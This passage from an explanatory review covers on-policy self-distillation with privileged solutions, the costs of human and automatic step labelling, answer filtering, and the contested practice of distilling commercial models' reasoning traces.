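Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, where each step is a command to the computer. They turned 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single-step exercises. The trained model fixed 8.6 per cent of the faults in a standard test, while a model trained by SFT from the same starting point fixed 4.2 per cent. The SFT model was trained on a different set of repairs, so some of the gap may come from the data.

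### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy distillation usually needs a stronger teacher to score the student's text. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, replaced it with a copy of the student that has access to the worked solution. They call the method on-policy self-distillation:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes a rollout of up to 1,024 tokens.
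2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's rollout, it calculates a probability for every possible next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for a problem $x$ with privileged solution $y^*$ and student rollout $\hat{y}$ is

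$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n}) \ln \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$, and $\hat{y}_{<n}$ is the rollout before position $n$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

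Suppose the student has written "Both numbers contain a 6" and gives "Cancel" a probability of 0.8 and "But" 0.2 as the next word. The teacher, which has seen the solution that divides by 16, gives "Cancel" 0.3 and "But" 0.7. The loss at this position is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58, and lowering it makes the student more likely to write "But".

The researchers cap each token's contribution at 0.05, because linking words often produced larger differences than mathematical terms and dominated the training. The cap can also remove useful corrections. In this example, the term for "But" is 0.88, so it would no longer affect the update.

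This procedure can give the student a reward for each token, but it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense because it doesn't check the student's answer. In a variant the researchers also tested, a token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the natural logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, even when all its rollouts would fail.

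The next table shows average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| SFT on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best results in 500 updates | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 updates | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best results in 100 updates | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

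Self-distillation used one short rollout per problem, while GRPO used eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The 1.7B model clearly improved. For the larger models, self-distillation's lead over GRPO was small and depended on choosing the checkpoints with the best test scores.

### The solution or the thinking mode?

Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a long trace before the answer. Zhao and colleagues had the student write with thinking off and the teacher score with thinking on, because this combination worked best. The teacher therefore had two advantages over the student, the solution and the thinking mode, and an improvement could come from either.

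In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) of Meta separated the effect of showing the teacher the solution from the effect of thinking mode. They trained the same three sizes of Qwen3 for 100 updates, using teachers with and without the solution and turning thinking on or off for the teacher and student. They then tested the students on five competitions, with thinking on or off.

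The largest lasting gains came when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, both in training and in the test. These gains didn't come from the solution, since students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers also saw the solution. The difference was 1.4 points at 1.7B, which could be chance, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. After 20 updates, the students whose teachers saw the solution had been one to two points ahead, but they had fallen behind by the end. When the students were tested with thinking on, the differences were small and mixed.

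Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage." The student learns to do with thinking off some of what the same model can already do with thinking on. This can look like a large improvement in reasoning if the student is compared only with the untrained model with thinking off. When the teacher, student and test all used the same mode, standard self-distillation produced no lasting gain.

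### Why a good solver can be a poor teacher

The worked solution made the teacher models better at solving problems. Qiu and Agarwal selected difficult MATH problems that each model had failed to solve in 12 attempts, then let the model try again with different information in the prompt. In a separate test, they cut off solutions just after a mistake and checked whether the model could fix or abandon the error and finish correctly.

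| Information in the prompt | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard problems solved** | | | |
| Problem only | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Solution to another problem | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Solution to this problem | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| **Recoveries after a mistake** | | | |
| Problem only | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Solution to another problem | 41.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Solution to this problem | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

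Some hard problems remained unsolved even though the answer was in the prompt. A problem counted as solved only if the response had valid reasoning as well as the right answer. A third of the improved responses closely copied the solution, and fewer than half were complete arguments that a reader could follow without it.

A teacher can recover from a student's mistake by following the solution, without recognising the mistake. To test recognition, the researchers took 200 student traces for each model size and made two prefixes from each trace, one ending before the first error and one ending after it. They asked the teacher whether the reasoning was correct so far. With the solution, teachers flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of the prefixes that contained an error. The 4B and 8B teachers flagged more errors without the solution. Teachers judged both prefixes correctly for only 6.5 to 13.0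 per cent of traces.

This test is limited because self-distillation uses the teacher's token probabilities, which could reflect an error that its written response doesn't mention. The researchers therefore also compared the teacher's probabilities with the student's. If the teacher's signal is sensitive to errors, the two should differ more on incorrect traces than on correct ones. In most settings, this comparison identified the incorrect trace about as often as random guessing would.

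They also let the teacher choose between four possible continuations just before a mistake. For the 1.7B model, the teacher's choices led to a correct solution 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for the student's own choices. There was no reliable difference for the larger models. The solution changed the teacher's probabilities in every setting, but a large change wasn't necessarily useful.

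A final experiment trained students on explicit corrections. The teacher used the solution and a repair instruction to continue from a mistake, and the researchers kept only correct continuations that made sense without the solution. After SFT on these, students were better at predicting similar corrections, but they recovered from mistakes no better than students trained with standard self-distillation. Training the 4B model only on corrections lowered its average on the five competitions by 7.3 points. The pilot was small, with about 100 questions per model, and the untrained models already recovered from most of the test mistakes, so there was little room for improvement.

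### Hints, outlines and other problems' solutions

If the gains don't come from the full solution, a shorter or unrelated text might work as well. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) prepared six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 problems, all ending with the same answer but showing different amounts of the reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, using a teacher with thinking on, then tested it with thinking on.

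| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Average length (tokens) | Gain over the untrained model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.8 |
| Answer to another problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| Answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.2 |
| Key points in order | 284 | 2.8 |
| Tidy solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Summary | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

More than half of the best gain occurred even when the teacher had no extra information. The tidy solution added 1.3 points, but this wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six versions. A full trace, almost ten times as long, added only 0.6. On the AIME and HMMT, students whose teachers saw the full trace gained 2.3 points on average, compared with 4.1 for those whose teachers saw only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal cite *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), which studies abstractions of solutions,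 as further evidence that a full solution may not be the best thing to show the teacher.

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a solution to a different problem and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint. The next table shows their results, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and the 2025 HMMT.

| Model | Teacher's thinking mode | Before training (%) | Solution to the same problem (%) | Solution to another problem (%) |
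|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | On | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| 4B | Off | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| 8B | Off | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

All the students wrote their training rollouts with thinking off. Giving the teacher the solution to another problem worked at least as well on average, and for the 8B model it was ten points better. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a worked example changes the teacher's writing, such as its structure, notation and stopping point, and that the student can learn from this. The example still has to be suitable, since physics problems with solutions made the results much worse and many responses repeated endlessly.

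The 8B student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.5 to 55.8 per cent with thinking off, but the untrained model scored 75.8 per cent with thinking on in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The training recovered part of an ability the model already had.

For the 4B model, where the teacher's thinking was turned off too, Ichihara and colleagues also tried a teacher that saw only the problem. The student's average fell to 0.8 per cent. The collapse is puzzling because, as Qiu and Agarwal point out, a teacher with the same parameters and input as the student should give the same probabilities, so the loss should be zero and training should not change the student. The cause may be some difference in how the software arranged the two prompts, since it padded them to a fixed length separately. The result seems to show that a worked example is essential when the thinking modes match, but this unexplained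 collapse makes that less certain.

Zhang and colleagues found that replacing a tidy solution or a list of key points with one for another problem lowered accuracy by about two points. This appears to conflict with the results of Ichihara and colleagues, but they presented the example to the teacher as belonging to a different problem. Mismatched text is more likely to mislead when it takes the place of the real solution. Zhang and colleagues also trained only one model for each of these comparisons.

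### Where the solution itself helps

The clearest test of the solution's value is a setting in which the teacher has no other advantage. If the teacher and student both have thinking on and the teacher sees only the problem, they start out identical and the student learns nothing. Any change when the teacher also sees the solution must therefore come from the solution. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiments, the three Qwen3 models trained with standard self-distillation ended training, after 100 updates, 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting level.

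Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance. After 50 updates, three versions of the solution had improved Qwen3-1.7B when it wrote short rollouts with thinking off, but all three made it worse when it wrote long ones with thinking on. One suggested cause is that a teacher given the solution has no need to reconsider, so it lowers the probability of words such as "wait". The evidence for this is weak, because teachers did so in both settings, and exempting these words from the training loss in short rollouts barely changed how often the students used them.

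A modified method, Purified OPSD, discounts whatever the teacher would predict from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's probabilities for the problem. Under the same conditions, it raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points after 100 updates. Qiu and Agarwal repeated the comparison with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a different open model, and changed only the teacher's target. Its average on the five competitions was 55.8 per cent before training, 52.4 with the standard target and 58.5 with the purified one. On programming problems, the purified version of Qwen3-4B scored 4 to 7 points higher than the standard version. These gains are small, but a teacher shown only the problem could not have produced the improvements on mathematics.

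The benefit also depends on the model. For SmolLM3-3B, another small open model, Zhang and colleagues found that showing the teacher the full trace added 2.0 points after 50 updates when they tested the student with thinking on. With thinking off, the same student scored 10.6 points lower than one whose teacher saw only the problem. After 100 updates, every version scored below its starting level with thinking on, but the one whose teacher saw the full trace lost the least.

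## What do traces cost to produce?

AdaBack, POPE and self-distillation all start from existing worked solutions. An answer-only dataset has none, so a developer who wants solutions, traces or step labels has to pay people for them or get them from a model. A model can be thousands of times cheaper, but its mistakes are harder to notice, and the company that owns it may forbid training on its output.

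### Paying people to label steps

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions for PRM800K, the set of human step labels used to train OpenAI's process reward model. They trained the model on about 800,000 of those labels, covering 75,000 solutions. The rest, about a quarter, had served as quality control or came from tasks that the labeller couldn't complete.

The researchers also had to learn how to use the labellers' time well. At first, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of the alternatives were nearly identical, and some solutions ran long with reasonable statements that made little progress. This phase produced only about 5 per cent of the labels. After that, labellers judged complete solutions and stopped at the first bad step. In each of ten rounds, the researchers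 mixed in 10 to 20 problems whose mistakes they had already marked, and removed labellers whose work had become too inaccurate.

To get enough problems, the researchers also moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set, which left only 500 for testing. Many later papers therefore test models on those 500.

Lightman and colleagues don't report what the labellers earned or how long they took, so any estimate of the cost rests on assumptions. At 30 seconds per label and $30 an hour, the labels would have taken about 9,000 hours and cost $270,000. At one minute per label and $60 an hour, they would have cost $1.09 million. These totals work out to between $0.34 and $1.36 per label kept, or $3.60 to $14.50 per solution. Choosing which solutions to label probably saved a lot of money. If the advantage in their simulation also held for human labels, training an equally good model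 on randomly chosen solutions would have required about 2.1 million usable labels.

### An answer key or a full solution?

An expert who supplies only an answer usually has to solve the problem first. Suppose experts earn $100 an hour and need 30 minutes to solve a problem, then either one minute to record the answer or 30 minutes to write out the steps. A second expert takes 15 minutes to check the written solution. The answer alone costs about $52, and the checked solution costs $125.

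This comparison favors the answer because it leaves out the cost of checking it. A second expert can check a bare number only by solving the problem again, which brings the cost of a checked answer to $102. On these assumptions, a checked step-by-step solution costs only about a fifth more.

The difference is much larger when the answer already exists. Competitions often publish their answers, and copying one takes the expert a minute, which costs $1.67. Writing a new solution still costs $125, 75 times as much. Writing solutions for all of DAPO-Math-17K, the answer-only set of competition problems, would cost about $2.1 million.

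A full trace would cost even more, because the expert would have to record every idea while still looking for the answer. Du and colleagues found that accounts people reconstruct afterwards are a poor substitute.

### Testing human derivations with a logic program

Human solutions contain errors even after people have checked them. P-FOLIO is a set of logic puzzles with human-written derivations, in which each step cites the premises or earlier steps that support it. Its creators had people cross-check the derivations, and Ansari and Liza (2026) then tested them with software in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*.

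In one puzzle, every monitor in a laboratory is cheaper than its original price, and a monitor called LG34 is in the laboratory. One step of the derivation uses these two premises to conclude that LG34 is cheaper than its original price. To check this step, the language model o3-mini translates the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language in which the dataset already stores the premises. A program called Z3 then tests whether the two premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows from the premises.

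Z3 tested 1,305 steps from 386 derivations, and 230 of them (17.6 per cent) didn't follow from the support they cited. Only 202 derivations (52.3 per cent) passed every test.

Most of the failures were incomplete citations. When Ansari and Liza let Z3 use all the premises of the puzzle, 191 of the 230 failed steps followed. For example, one derivation concludes that a German politician belonged to two parliaments, but cites only the premise about his memberships, not the one that identifies him as a German politician.

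The researchers examined the other 39 steps by hand. They attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to bad translations and seven to mistakes in the dataset's formal annotations. In one of the human errors, a premise was that a song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it was neither.

Clear reasoning errors made up 1.6 per cent of the tested steps. That rate is low for derivations of about four steps, but if errors were equally likely at every step, a 30-step solution would have a 38 per cent chance of containing at least one.

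The true rate could be higher or lower. Among 50 steps that had passed, Ansari and Liza found four whose translations didn't match the original wording. They also tested only puzzles whose formal premises supported the stated answer, which excluded 354 puzzles.

The effect of an incomplete citation depends on how a developer uses the derivation. When a model is trained to imitate the derivation, the question still contains every premise. But a grader that checks each step only against its cited support would mark a true conclusion as unsupported.

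### Eight million continuations

Automatic step labelling replaces human labellers with computation. The Monte Carlo method needs 8 million continuations to label 100,000 ten-step solutions, with eight continuations from each step. A teacher model that answers each of 100,000 problems once writes only 100,000 responses.

The number of continuations exaggerates the work, since those that start near the end of a solution are short. If a solution has $S$ steps of $\ell$ tokens each, and the model continues $K$ times from each step, it writes about

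$$K\,\ell\,\frac{S(S-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With eight continuations and ten steps of 100 tokens, that is 36,000 tokens to label a 1,000-token solution, or 3.6 billion for the whole set.

Renting an Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip, cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index figure published with The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If one chip can generate 5,000 tokens per second with a small model, the job takes 200 hours and costs about $1,400. At the rates estimated for PRM800K, people would charge $340,000 to $1.36 million to label the same million steps.

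However, the cost rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. A 10,000-token trace with 100 steps needs about 4 million tokens of continuations. Labelling 100,000 such traces would take 22,000 hours on the same chip and cost $158,000.

Developers can save much of this if they only want to find the first mistake. In their survey of reasoning data, Li and colleagues mention OmegaPRM, which searches for it. A search that halves the remaining stretch each time would test about seven places in a 100-step trace. Such a search works well only if the continuations stop succeeding after the first mistake, but a strong model often corrects itself.

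Sampling a teacher once per problem costs about as much as labelling short solutions. If an openly available reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per problem and a chip generates 1,000 tokens per second, 100,000 traces take 278 hours on one chip and cost about $2,000. A commercial model is more expensive. Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, or half that for batched work. The same number of tokens would cost $50,000 at the full price.

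| Material for one problem | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, not checked | 31 minutes of an expert's time | $52 |
| Worked solution, checked | 75 minutes of experts' time | $125 |
| Human labels for about ten steps | 30 to 60 seconds per label | $3.60 to $14.50 |
| Monte Carlo labels for ten steps | 36,000 tokens | 1.4 cents |
| Monte Carlo labels for 100 steps | 4 million tokens | $1.58 |
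| Trace from an openly available teacher | 10,000 tokens | 2 cents |

The chip speeds are assumptions too, but even a tenfold error would leave the last of these far cheaper than an expert's solution.

### What an answer filter lets through

After sampling traces from a teacher model, developers usually discard those with wrong final answers. This filter costs almost nothing, but it keeps traces that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a test of how well models locate errors, which found many such solutions. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, 51.8 per cent of the solutions with correct answers were invalid. Those solutions came from models released in 2024 or earlier, so a current teacher should do better.

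Filtering also changes the mix of problems. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 easy problems and 50,000 hard ones, and the teacher solves 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. The filter keeps 45,000 easy problems and 15,000 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from half to a quarter.

A developer can restore the balance between easy and hard problems by resampling the hard ones until a response reaches the right answer, but this doesn't make the reasoning any sounder. If a teacher model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning in 1 per cent of its attempts and by unsound reasoning in 2 per cent, two thirds of the responses that pass the filter will be unsound, however many the developer samples. Monte Carlo labels don't fix this because they also depend on the final answer.

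Some flawed traces may do little harm in SFT, because models in the experiments learned almost as well from traces with wrong answers. They are more of a problem if the developer uses them to train a scorer to recognize sound reasoning. The developer can only find out how common they are by reading a sample. If an expert spends 15 minutes on each of 200 traces, the work costs $5,000 and gives the share of unsound ones to within about 7 percentage points. That is more than twice the cost of generating all 100,000 traces with the openly available teacher.

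### Who may train on a model's traces?

Several leading companies don't let customers see their models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the visible thinking text is always a summary of the raw trace. Many of Anthropic's models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. The price is the same either way, so a customer can pay for 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receive a one-paragraph summary or no thinking text.

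OpenAI's terms also restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The article adds that distillation itself isn't illegal.

Distillation is attractive because a developer pays for another model's answer once and can train any number of models on it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages.

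In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objected to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges in about two months.

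DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on 800,000 responses, a twentieth as many as the 16 million exchanges. But an exchange can be a short question or a failed attempt, so we can't tell from the totals how many usable training examples the laboratories obtained.

By September, Anthropic was reporting campaigns from seven laboratories in China, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry replied that the US accusations had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports.

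The agencies advise US companies to watch for unusual accounts and traffic, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. Altered responses could be hard to filter out, because a response with changed steps but a correct final answer would pass an answer check. Legitimate customers whom a company wrongly suspected would also receive altered responses.

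There are signs that the safeguards against distillation are working. In November, The Business Times reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards and expected new US restrictions on computing power to push the release into 2027. The article also forecast that Moonshot's releases could slow from every six months to once a year or less because of the loss of overseas computing power, not the loss of traces.

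It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Developers can avoid hidden traces by using a model they can run themselves. OpenThoughts and OpenR1-Math-220k used DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is fully visible. But an open model may itself have learned from a closed one, so the original source of the material can remain unclear. Li and colleagues warn that a teacher model can also pass on its formatting, how it expresses uncertainty and when it tends to stop, and that traces can leak private information. They recommend recording the origin of each training example.

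### Which source suits which task?

Paying people to write traces is hard to justify when answers can be checked automatically, as with mathematics problems that have numerical answers or programs that have tests. The model can write its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and if it never succeeds on a problem, a teacher model can supply a trace for about 2 cents. Experts are more useful for checking the answer keys and reading a sample of the traces.

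It is much harder to do without experts in fields such as medical advice, where no program can tell a good response from a bad one. But experts can't grade every attempt in a large training run. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts. At five minutes each, grading that many would take experts about 440,000 hours and cost $44 million at $100 an hour. Experts could instead write a rubric for each of 10,000 questions. At 30 minutes per rubric, this would cost $500,000, and a model could use the rubrics to grade any number of attempts.

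The dataset then depends on that model's judgement. Li and colleagues point out that superficial features of a response can mislead a model acting as judge. They recommend publishing the full grading setup with the data, since the choice of judge, its prompt or its rubrics can determine what the trained model learns. The developer also has to keep paying experts to grade some responses, to check whether the judge still agrees with them.

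Costs vary more for tasks without a short answer. A proof assistant can check formal proofs with little effort, but translating ordinary proofs into a formal language isn't reliable. Even for P-FOLIO's simple puzzles, o3-mini produced no usable translation for 143 of the 1,514 steps. A trained verifier like DeepSeek's doesn't need a translation, but the experts who grade its training examples have to understand the proofs.

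In software repair, most of the expense is in building the environment, which consists of a copy of the program, the fault, and tests that fail until someone fixes the fault. Each repair attempt then produces a trace of commands and results for only the cost of computation. Li and colleagues recommend storing these attempts so that others can replay them.

A proof checker or a set of tests can't verify a legal opinion or a research plan. A developer can generate drafts for a few cents each, but an expert has to judge whether the argument is sound, and two experts may disagree.
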